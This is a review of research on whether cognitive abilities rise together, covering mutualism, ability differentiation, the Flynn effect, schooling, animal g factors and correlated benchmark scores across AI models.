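Unlike theories that posit a fixed common cause, mutualism predicts that the g factor should be weak in early life and then strengthen, because the correlations build up during development.

Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The share of variance in total scores that g accounted for rose only slightly between the ages of 2.5 and about 10. Much, and perhaps all, of this rise came from differences in the number of tests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the results did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations.

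The g factor might have formed before the age of 2.5, when these data begin. A study of infants aged 7 and 12 months provides some evidence for this, since it found much weaker correlations than are usual in older children. The model can also produce an early and stable g factor. When the researchers raised the couplings from 0.05 to 0.065, the g factor reached its full strength before average ability rose noticeably.

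That solution fits the timing but no longer fits human correlations, a problem the paper does not discuss. With 16 abilities, a coupling of 0.065 implies correlations of 0.99 and a multiplier of 40. Other settings might fit both the timing and the correlations, but the simple version with equal couplings does not seem to.

Gignac made a different argument in 2016. He looked at what groups of similar tests still have in common after g is removed, and thought it fitted a g factor better than mutualism. *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016) used simulations to show that the argument's main premise was incorrect.

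The model also predicts that early test scores are weak predictors of adult ability, because neither starting levels nor growth speeds affect the steady state. *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a long-running study of twins in Colorado that fits this prediction: scores from infancy were only weakly related to ability in adulthood. But this does little to favour mutualism over a common cause, because the simulated population with correlated limits and no couplings showed the same pattern, which follows from the shape of the growth curve.

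### Whether vocabulary and reasoning help each other

A more direct test is to see whether people who are strong in one ability later gain more in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* did this with 784 people aged 14 to 25 (one version of the paper gives 785), of whom 563 took the tests again about a year and a half later. One test asked them to define words, and the other to complete patterns of shapes. The analysis used this equation, and a matching one for vocabulary:

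gain in reasoning = β × starting reasoning + γ × starting vocabulary

The β term accounts for people near their ceiling having less to gain, and the γ term is the help from vocabulary. The researchers compared three models. In the first, a single g factor underlay both abilities. The second represented Cattell's investment theory, in which people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. The third, the mutualism model, allowed help in both directions.

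The mutualism model fitted the data far better than the other two. On a standard measure of misfit, where values below 0.05 are good, the g factor model scored 0.107, investment theory 0.099 and mutualism 0.000. The researchers still think it most likely that g and mutualism operate together, with mutual help between abilities enlarging differences that already exist in early childhood.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at about 6, 7 and 8 years old. Help between the abilities was stronger at younger ages, as the earlier study had predicted. Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children with and without language disorder*, followed 501 children from about 8 to 13, although only 196 remained at the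 last round. The children took different tests, matching words to pictures and copying patterns with coloured blocks.

| Study | Ages | Effect of vocabulary on later gains in reasoning | Effect of reasoning on later gains in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* | 14–25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Kievit and colleagues | 6–8 | 0.33, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.28 |
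| Griffiths and colleagues | 7–13 | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.29 |

Where there are two figures, they are for successive intervals between tests. Effects are in standardised units, so 0.20 means that a person one standard deviation higher in vocabulary gained 0.20 standard deviations more in reasoning than others who started at the same level of reasoning. These effects are not the couplings in the 2006 equation, and we can't use them to work out how close humans are to the threshold.

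The effects were about equally strong in children with and without language disorder. But Griffiths and colleagues describe a study in which reading and IQ improved each other in typical readers, while in poor readers reading did not improve IQ. Couplings may therefore differ between people as well as between abilities, although the standard model treats them as the same for everyone.

### The objection from regression to the mean

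Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate in latent change score models* that the results from adolescents may be a statistical illusion. Two pupils might both score 30 on a reasoning test, one with a large vocabulary and the other with a small one. Vocabulary and reasoning go together, so the pupil with the large vocabulary is probably a better reasoner who had a bad day, and the other is probably a weaker one who had a good day. On a second test, the first pupil's score will tend to rise and the other's to fall, even if neither pupil's reasoning has changed. An analysis that compares people with the same starting score will therefore make it look as if vocabulary helped reasoning grow.

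Sorjonen and colleagues confirmed this with simulated people whose abilities never changed. They then reanalysed the original data without adjusting for the starting score, and the effects almost disappeared. The effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning was 0.203 for people with equal starting scores in reasoning. But people with larger vocabularies also tended to start with higher reasoning scores (a link of 0.374), and those with higher scores gained less (−0.602). The overall effect was 0.203 − 0.374 × 0.602, or −0.02, so people with large vocabularies gained no more in reasoning than anyone else.

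They also ran the analysis backwards in time. If vocabulary improves reasoning, the effect should change sign when the later test comes first. It stayed slightly positive, but it was too small to distinguish from zero, so this is only weak evidence against that claim.

The objection is serious but does not refute mutualism. In the growth equation, an ability grows more slowly as it approaches its ceiling, so people who score high on both abilities have less room to improve. This could cancel out real help between the abilities and leave an overall effect close to zero. But regression to the mean predicts the same pattern, and the data are poorly suited to separating the two explanations because scores grew so little. The average reasoning score rose only from 29.0 to 29.6 out of 35, and the average vocabulary score from 58.6 to 59.0.

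The abilities of the children aged 6 to 8 were growing faster, which makes these children a better test. Kievit and colleagues also checked whether their method would find mutual help where none existed. They simulated 1,000 data sets in which a single g factor drove all the growth, and the method correctly identified the g factor in 999. This suggests that the method rarely mistakes growth driven by a g factor for mutual help, but the simulations did not cover the case that Sorjonen and colleagues describe, in which two separate abilities correlate and neither changes.

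A newer dispute has had a similar result. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen and two colleagues simulated data with the same correlations as the study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren and fitted five models to them. The original model suggested that learning increased later reasoning (an effect of 0.29), but the effect of reasoning on learning could have been due to chance. Two models that ran backwards in time implied that each ability reduced the other's growth. A fourth showed no effects, and a fifth, which included no direct influence between the abilities, also fitted well.

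So the positive effects replicate, but only in analyses that adjust for the starting score. An experiment would avoid the problem. Griffiths and colleagues recommend improving the language skills of children with language disorder and testing whether this also improves their other abilities.

### How the help might work beyond human level

If the help is real, a forecast also depends on how it works. A larger vocabulary might make it easier to break a problem into parts and keep those parts in mind. This could continue in a more capable mind as long as its problems kept getting harder to describe. But the help might also come from outside, as when teachers notice a child's large vocabulary and offer more demanding classes, which then improve reasoning as well. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* allows for such links with motivation and the environment, and suggests they might help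 explain the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the generations. A mind far beyond its teachers might have nobody to set it harder work, and these links would then weaken.

The difference between children and adolescents suggests that help may weaken with age in any case. The 2017 study raises the possibility that abilities help one another only early in development, with other processes taking over later. Weaker help could cancel a large increase in the limits. If every limit doubled from 3 to 6 while the couplings fell from 0.05 to 0.03, each of the 16 abilities would end at 10.9, slightly below its starting level of 12.

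## Checking the predictions against rising and high human ability

Nobody has scaled up a human mind, but people already differ widely in ability, and average test scores rose substantially during the twentieth century. If one cause raises every ability, gains should be largest on the tests that load most heavily on g. If abilities share elements or help one another, improving one should improve others. Studies of high-ability people, later generations, schooling and other species partly test these predictions.

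### Weaker correlations among abler people

Ability differentiation is the finding that correlations between tests are weaker among people of higher ability. Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs, and called this the law of diminishing returns. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, quote his explanation that the more g a person already has, "the less advantage accrues to his ability from further increments in it". They compare this to lifting a moderately heavy weight, where extra energy helps a weak person a lot but makes little difference to a strong person.

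In their simplest forms, the common-cause, sampling and mutualism models predict equally strong correlations at every level of ability. Each adds up independent quantities that follow a bell curve, and such totals are related in the same way across the whole range. Process overlap theory predicts differentiation, meaning that correlations are weaker at higher ability than at lower ability, where weak control holds back every task.

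One large data set shows the usual size of the effect. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, describe a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. The researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on one test, then calculated how much of the variance in the other tests a single component accounted for:

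| Test used to divide the children | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Space relations | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| Numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% |

The figures in the first row correspond to typical loadings of 0.66 and 0.60, so the general component was only slightly weaker among the high scorers.

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from a century of research. Correlations and g loadings fell as ability rose, and the size of the trend hardly changed over that century. This trend is an average, and Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, point out that little more than half of the studies confirmed it directly. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 people and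 mostly supported ability differentiation in children and adults.

Newer studies fit a curve to everyone's scores instead of dividing people into groups:

score = loading × g + c × g²

If c is negative, each further increase in g adds less to the score. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* pooled 29 samples from German test standardisations, with 42,207 children and adolescents, and found an average c of −0.046 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028). At that average, on a test with a loading of 0.7, raising g from 3 to 2 standard deviations below average would add 0.93 standard deviations to the score, while raising it from 2 to 3 above average would add 0.47.

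If every test had the same curve, abilities would still rise together, only more slowly, but the curves can differ. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade, testing them up to seven times in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Of their 34 estimates of c, 26 were negative, two were positive and six could have been due to chance. In fifth grade, mathematics and reading had almost the same loading (0.84 and 0.83), but c was −0.120 for mathematics and nearly zero for reading. A child 3 standard deviations above average in g would therefore be expected to score 2.5 standard deviations above average in reading but only 1.4 in mathematics.

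Mutualism predicts that correlations strengthen as abilities develop, but the evidence on age is weaker and less consistent. Blum and Holling found that correlations increased with age, while the German meta-analysis found no reliable change during childhood and adolescence. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) analyzed 4,129 Germans who took the Wechsler tests. According to Petrova's description in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (2026), g weakened from early childhood to the first school years, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty. Mutualism could explain the strengthening, but its standard form does not predict the early weakening. Ability differentiation appeared at every age and was strongest in young adults.

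### Tests and samples that imitate the effect

An easy test can make correlations look weaker among able people. Suppose a test has 30 questions, and two pupils could have answered 32 and 40 questions of that difficulty. Both score 30, so the difference between them is lost and can't contribute to the test's correlation with other measures.

Fogarty and Stankov therefore expected the effect to reverse on harder tasks. If a weight is far too heavy for a weak person, a little extra energy won't help them, but it may let a strong person lift it. They gave 25 high-ability and 20 low-ability boys four ordinary tests and two tasks that each required doing two tests at once, such as finding hidden figures while remembering a sequence of tones. The tests had more in common in the high-ability group. In a second study, on easy tests of perceptual speed, the correlations were the same in both groups.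 These samples are too small to settle much. With 20 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

Their argument still matters for a scaled mind. If correlations depend on how hard the tasks are for the people doing them, weak correlations among able people on ordinary tests would not mean that their abilities had become less related, and harder problems might bring the correlations back.

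Korneev and colleagues used simulations to see whether a modern statistical method could tell real differentiation from an artefact. In one data set, loadings really did fall as ability rose. Another had no such effect, but its scale was slightly distorted, as if the test contained more easy questions than hard ones. A score of 2 standard deviations above average became 1.91, and a score of 2 below became 2.11 below. A third data set also had no real effect, but left out people above a certain level of ability. The method estimated how much the loadings on the narrower abilities changed with each standard deviation of general ability:

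| Simulated data | Estimated change in loadings |
|---|---|
| Real differentiation | −0.018 to −0.031 |
| Too many easy questions | −0.018 to −0.046 |
| Ablest people left out | −0.063 to −0.086 |

Both artefacts looked at least as strong as the real effect. Other parts of the results differed between the data sets, but Korneev and colleagues concluded that the method could not clearly tell them apart.

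In *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen and Melin (2020) showed with another simulation that illness, low motivation or trouble with the language can also produce the pattern. A pupil with a fever will probably do badly on every test that day, which makes scores rise and fall together among low scorers. Process overlap theory describes the same mechanism, but there the shared limit is a lasting weakness in control.

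Artefacts can also hide a real effect. Some researchers look for two signs of differentiation: a distribution of g with a longer tail at the low end, and more unexplained variation among people with high g. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin examined these signs in data on intelligence tests, reaction times, Olympic decathlons and incomes. The link between a person's average performance and its variability pushed the two signs in opposite directions, and they appeared together in only about 1% of cases. So a study that fails to find both signs is weak evidence against differentiation. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) is a typical unclear case. In a large sample of British twins, g was weaker in the high-ability group at ages 7, 9 and 10, but the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance.

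Ability differentiation is probably real but small. It modestly favours a shared limit over the simplest versions of the other models. Besides process overlap theory, it would fit a common cause with diminishing effects, or mutualism if abilities helped one another less at high levels. Data from the children in the American study provide some evidence against process overlap theory's multiplication rule. If control multiplies the value of a specific skill, the skill should add more to the scores of children with high g. In 23 of the 34 estimates, it added less, and in only six did it clearly add more. But g is not a direct measure of control, and the scoring scale also affects this comparison.

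### Worst performance as a guide to ability

A related finding, the worst-performance rule, is that people's slow responses correlate more strongly with their intelligence than their fast responses do. The evidence comes mostly from reaction-time tasks, in which people respond to a simple signal many times and researchers sort each person's responses by speed. People with lower intelligence scores can sometimes respond very quickly, but they respond very slowly more often. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* cites a meta-analysis of 23 data sets, with 3,767 participants, that supports the rule.

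The worst performance rule also applies to memory. According to *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, the smallest number of words a person recalls from any list is more closely related to IQ than the largest number. The rule is strongest for relatively complex tasks. But Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues (2020), in *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*, mention a proposal to rename it, because average performance seems to predict ability about as well as worst performance does, and only best performance is clearly a poorer predictor.

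Lapses of control would explain this well. If they do, g partly measures consistency on simple tasks, and a mind that always performed at its best could gain nothing more from greater consistency. But differences in variability could also explain the pattern. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin point to research on income, where the pattern reverses and intelligence correlates most strongly with people's best years. More intelligent people have less variable reaction times but more variable incomes, and this difference seems to determine whether people's best or worst results predict intelligence better. The rule therefore adds little to the case for a shared limit.

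### Rising scores across generations

The Flynn effect is the rise in average IQ scores over the generations. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, estimate it at about 3 points a decade over at least the twentieth century. At that rate, the average would rise by 30 points, or 2 standard deviations, in a hundred years. Genetic change is too slow to explain this, so most of the cause must be environmental.

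If the rise in test scores came from a single common cause, each test should have gained in proportion to its loading, but the gains don't seem to follow that pattern. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores have risen about twice as much for fluid reasoning as for acquired knowledge. It also reports that most studies have found smaller gains on tests with higher loadings, although some have found the opposite.

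Giangrande and colleagues tested the question with data from 1,187 American twins born over several decades. The twins took up to three successive versions of the Wechsler test for children at ages 7 to 15, between 1957 and 1999. The analysis divided the gain on each of 11 subtests into two parts:

gain on a subtest = loading × gain in g + direct gain

The direct gains were not all zero, so the Flynn effect was not only a rise in g. Nonverbal subtests, such as copying patterns with blocks, gained more than their loadings implied, and verbal subtests gained less. Nonverbal IQ rose more than verbal IQ when the researchers compared versions of the test, but verbal IQ rose slightly more when they compared children born at different times.

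Test scores can rise without a rise in ability. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever generation they belong to. A test would not be invariant if, for example, a generation that grew up with number puzzles did better at completing series without being better at reasoning in general. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* describes the frequent failure of tests to meet this condition as a major finding of recent research. Such a failure can also make ability appear to fall when it hasn't. In France, scores on the Wechsler test for adults seemed to fall between 1999 and 2009, but Andrzejewski and colleagues cite a reanalysis that traced the fall to questions that worked differently for the groups tested in those two years.

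Some changes remain when researchers check for this. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared samples totalling 1,392 Austrians who took the same test in 2005, 2011 and 2018. Performance improved on all six subtests, from 0.21 standard deviations in verbal comprehension to 0.91 in numerical reasoning. The test appeared to measure the same abilities in 2011 and 2018, but the 2005 data could not be fully checked because answers to individual questions were missing. The positive manifold weakened slightly, with a single factor accounting for 90.8% of the variance in 2005 and 89.2% in 2018, but this could have been chance. The direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size, because the largest gain is equivalent to about 14 IQ points in 13 years, far above the usual rate, and the 2005 sample did not match the population in age and sex.

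In Austria, abilities grew together but also diverged, since every ability rose but some rose about four times as much as others. Andrzejewski and colleagues cite other recent research in which acquired knowledge improved, spatial orientation and working memory got worse, and processing speed stayed the same. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population-Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found falling scores in figural reasoning on a test that passed the check. These declines are not necessarily tradeoffs, because an ability can fall for reasons unrelated to the rise of another.

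The Flynn effect is fairly strong evidence that average human performance did not rise through g alone. Some researchers call the gains "hollow" for this reason. Others think better conditions let people specialise, so they expect uneven gains. We cannot tell from the effect whether sampling or mutualism is right, because better conditions could have strengthened some elements more than others (sampling) or raised the limits of a few abilities that then helped the rest (mutualism). Even a common-cause model fits the pattern if the environment changed the specific parts of the scores.

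### What schooling improves

Schooling is a more specific change than the general improvement in living conditions, and it aims to make people better at particular things. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data from 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at age 70. The early scores allowed the researchers to account for brighter children tending to stay in school longer. They compared models in which education improved the later scores by raising g with models in which it improved particular skills directly. A model with only direct effects on particular skills fit the data best.

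This is evidence that a large, lasting influence on test scores can act without changing g. It doesn't prove that schooling caused the gains, because nobody assigned the children to longer or shorter educations, and those who stayed in school longer may have differed in ways that the test at age 11 did not measure.

How much this result counts against a common cause depends on what g is. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* explains that if g is an underlying trait that causes differences in specific abilities, the evidence suggests that education does not directly change it. But if g only emerges from specific abilities that influence one another, education can act only on those abilities, so we would expect this result.

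But mutualism still has a difficulty, because it predicts that improvements in some abilities should spread to others. In the model with 16 equally coupled abilities, if schooling raised the limits of four abilities by 1 point each, those four would rise by 1.71 points and the other twelve by 0.76, or 44% as much. A gain that reached every ability would look at least partly like a rise in g, but Ritchie and colleagues found no such rise. Schooling might still have a narrow effect if the couplings between adult abilities are weak or mainly connect closely related skills. The sampling explanation has the same difficulty.

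The American children's abilities became more distinct during the school years. Bardach and colleagues gave each test score two loadings, one on g and one on a factor for its own subject. In mathematics, the g loading fell only slightly between the start of kindergarten and the spring of fourth grade, from 0.88 to 0.84. The loading on the mathematics factor rose from almost zero to 0.41, which corresponds to about 17% of the variance. Reading showed a similar pattern. This fits Cattell's investment theory, since children differ in their interests and opportunities to learn. So children can all improve at mathematics and reading while their abilities in the two become more distinct, even though g matters about as much as before.

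### Mathematical and verbal ability at the top

People with exceptional ability are the nearest living approximation to a mind beyond the human range. A common way to describe their profiles is ability tilt, the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal scores. The correlation of 0.72 between the two main sections of the SAT makes it possible to work out how much tilt to expect if nothing special happens at the top. With both scores in standard deviations, their difference has a standard deviation of

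√(2 × (1 − 0.72)) = 0.75

The average gap between the two scores, whichever is higher, is then about 0.6 standard deviations, or 9 points on the IQ scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gap is the same for people in the top 1% of combined scores as for everyone else. If ability differentiation lowered the correlation at the top to 0.5, the average gap there would be 0.8 standard deviations. Even then, most people in that group would be well above average in both abilities.

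The gap looks larger when researchers choose people for one ability. With a correlation of 0.72, someone 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics has an expected verbal score 0.72 × 4, or about 2.9, standard deviations above average. This difference follows from the imperfect correlation and does not mean that their mathematical talent came at the expense of their verbal ability. People chosen for exceptional verbal ability would show the opposite tilt.

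Choosing people by their combined score can even create an apparent tradeoff. Among the top 1%, the same figures imply a correlation of about −0.25 between mathematical and verbal scores, although neither ability lowers the other. This happens because someone with a modest verbal score can qualify only with a very high mathematical score. Evidence of tradeoffs among prodigies, scientists or students at selective universities is therefore weak unless it accounts for how they were chosen.

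Tilt is more than random error. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reviews research showing that, after g is removed from mathematical and verbal scores, the remainder still has some value for predicting outcomes such as college grades, subjects of study and jobs. For the forecast, it matters most whether gaps grow with ability. The common-cause model predicts widening gaps only between tests with different loadings. Mathematical and verbal tests usually have similar loadings, so the gap between them is a poor test of that prediction.

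### General factors in other species

Animals allow comparisons over a much wider range of ability. A general factor exists in many species. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, collect estimates of how much of the variance in performance it explains: 32.2% in mice, 54.5% in rats, 19% in cleaner fish and 30% across a group of 12 kinds of mammals, birds and fish. There are exceptions, such as song sparrows, whose performance took two factors to explain, perhaps because the tests were unreliable (*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*).

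The most surprising result came from honeybees. In an earlier experiment, bees had to learn which colour or smell came with sugar, then learn the reverse, and then learn that two rewarded signals brought no reward when they appeared together. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a general factor that accounted for 46.8% of the variance with colours and 52.3% with smells. The samples were equivalent to only 29 and 21 bees, too few for the exact percentages to be reliable.

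If they are even roughly right, though, g is about as prominent in bees as in people, for whom Warne and Burningham's average was 45.9%. Bees are far less capable than people, so the strength of the general factor doesn't indicate how able a species is. It shows how consistently individuals of the same species differ.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the factor may also have different causes in different species. Simple nervous systems contain few types of cell, so a virus or mutation that damages one type could impair almost everything an animal does. In more complex brains, the factor may also reflect a system that coordinates specialised abilities to solve unfamiliar problems. Improving that coordination might raise ability without limit, unlike repairing damage, which would stop helping once no damage was left.

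Species also differ in brain structure. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* cites a meta-analysis in which some kinds of primates did better than others across a range of tasks. This somewhat supports the idea that abilities increase together over large differences. But the paper warns that the correlations between species might not have the same cause as those between people, and could even be spurious. For example, a species that is calm around researchers might do better on every task.

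Abilities also clearly diverge between species. Dogs are far better than people at tracking by smell, and bats can hunt in the dark by echo. These abilities depend partly on sense organs, so they are weaker evidence about thinking than a difference in memory or reasoning would be, but they do show that greater general ability does not bring every useful capacity with it. *A Modular Mind?* describes the wider dispute, in which some scientists think minds consist largely of specialised parts that evolved separately. They point to children who develop unusually early in one area and to brain damage that affects some abilities but not others. Like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, these comparisons do not settle the cause.

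### The limits of human data

The curve for ability differentiation shows how quickly human results become unreliable outside the range of ability they came from. With a loading of 0.7 and the German average for c, the expected score peaks at 2.7 standard deviations above average, when g is 7.6 above. Beyond that point, the equation implies that more g would make performance worse. For fifth-grade mathematics in the American data, the peak comes when g is only 3.5 standard deviations above average, a level that about four of the 17,979 children would exceed. No theory predicts such a decline. The equation describes a slight bend among ordinary children, and a curve that levelled off or kept rising slowly could fit the same scores about as well.

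Most of the evidence also comes from comparing different people. Studies of the Flynn effect compare generations, and the schooling study compares people who had more education with people who had less. Neither kind of study raises one ability in a single mind and measures what happens to the others. Training experiments come closer, but the working memory studies raised scores on the practised tasks by only about 0.8 standard deviations. A forecast for a mind 10 standard deviations above the human average would have to extend that result more than twelvefold.

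## Reading correlated benchmark scores across AI models

Researchers also look for the positive manifold in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) as a test. They then calculate correlations, loadings and a g factor with the same formulas that Spearman's successors use for people. Most of the models are language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems.

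### How models differ from human test-takers

A population of models differs greatly from a population of people. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train different models on overlapping collections of internet text, and know the popular benchmarks in advance. Many models are also near-copies, because anyone can download a public model, train it slightly further and submit it to a leaderboard under a new name. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from one leaderboard and kept only 591 for their main analysis, mostly because the others were too similar. A table of scores from thousands of models may therefore contain much less information than one from thousands of people.

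Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions. Measurement error therefore lowers the correlations between their scores much less than it does for people.

### Three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first study of this kind, covering 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance: comprehension (33%), language modelling (predicting the next piece of text, 31%) and reasoning (17%). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, but a second method, better suited to small samples, also found three factors.

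Larger models tended to be better at all three. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, went with better reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability might impair others. Their scores for individual models make this less clear. They include four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, each with an original and an instruction-tuned version:

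| Size | Language modelling, original | Language modelling, tuned | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| Babbage | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Curie | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Davinci (largest) | 0.13 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 3.58 |

The three smaller models got worse at language modelling and hardly changed in reasoning, while the largest improved at both. So none of the four pairs shows a clear trade-off between the two abilities, although the correlations across all 29 models suggest one. The two versions of each model came out at least 20 months apart, so tuning was probably not the only difference between them.

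A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a much stronger general factor. All correlations between their 12 tests were positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had expected four broad abilities beneath it, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

They give 0.45 to 0.50 as the usual average correlation in people. Precise measurement explains some of the gap, since the average fell to 0.63 among the six tests with the fewest questions. The choice of tests probably matters too. None measured spatial ability, memory span or processing speed, and human scores also correlate more highly, at 0.55 to 0.60, when all the tests are verbal.

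The general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

### The general factor in newer models

Across the benchmarks it tracks, the research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as one coding test predicts another.

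These figures depend heavily on which models were tested. One measure covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order may differ from test to test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the same kind of data using principal components, which are weighted sums of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. A principal component resembles a factor, but a factor covers only what the tests have in common. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer,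 but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

Because one dimension describes the scores so well, Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that links the index to the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (index − difficulty)))

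A model whose index equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The curve of score against index flattens near 0% and 100%, where scores are little help in telling which model is better, so harder benchmarks are needed as models improve. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

A rising index is weak evidence that abilities are growing together, because the method assumes a single dimension. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indexes for some fields. A model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall, which means it does less well on other benchmarks than its mathematics score would suggest.

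*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most recent large analysis, used a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The sample had 421 model configurations, of which 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools did not form a separate factor. One model can appear several times at different levels of reasoning effort, so the 96 configurations are not all independent.

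Zhu also hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11. For the four work-related benchmarks, using three factors instead of a single general score reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the hidden scores have a variance of 1. The advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A single score therefore misses something about these models, but apparently not much.

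### Abilities beneath the general factor

Larger samples make it possible to estimate narrower factors alongside the general one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by 0.52. The effects on the other five specific factors ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Abilities therefore improved together as models got larger, but knowledge improved most.

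Hardy and colleagues also report a possible tradeoff. Models with a chat template, a standard format for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to following instructions but 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of what the researchers call "soft reasoning". Training a model to follow instructions may therefore impair more flexible reasoning. But the models also differ in other ways, and the MuSR estimate was much less stable than the instruction-following estimate (0.47 against 0.99, where 1 is perfectly stable). The paper also describes this kind of reasoning as slightly worse in larger models, but its estimate is slightly positive (0.04) and almost completely unstable (0.07).

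How much one factor dominates also depends on the scale used for the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks. With ordinary percentage scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then converted the same scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

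### Krakauer's claim that the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then began to break up. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided them into four periods. The figures below are for the models in each period with scores on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding:

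| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, most developers followed the same recipe of larger models and more data. The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks models have started to specialise and to hand some kinds of work to tools such as code interpreters. If he is right, the change would resemble ability differentiation in people, and correlations might weaken further as AI systems improve.

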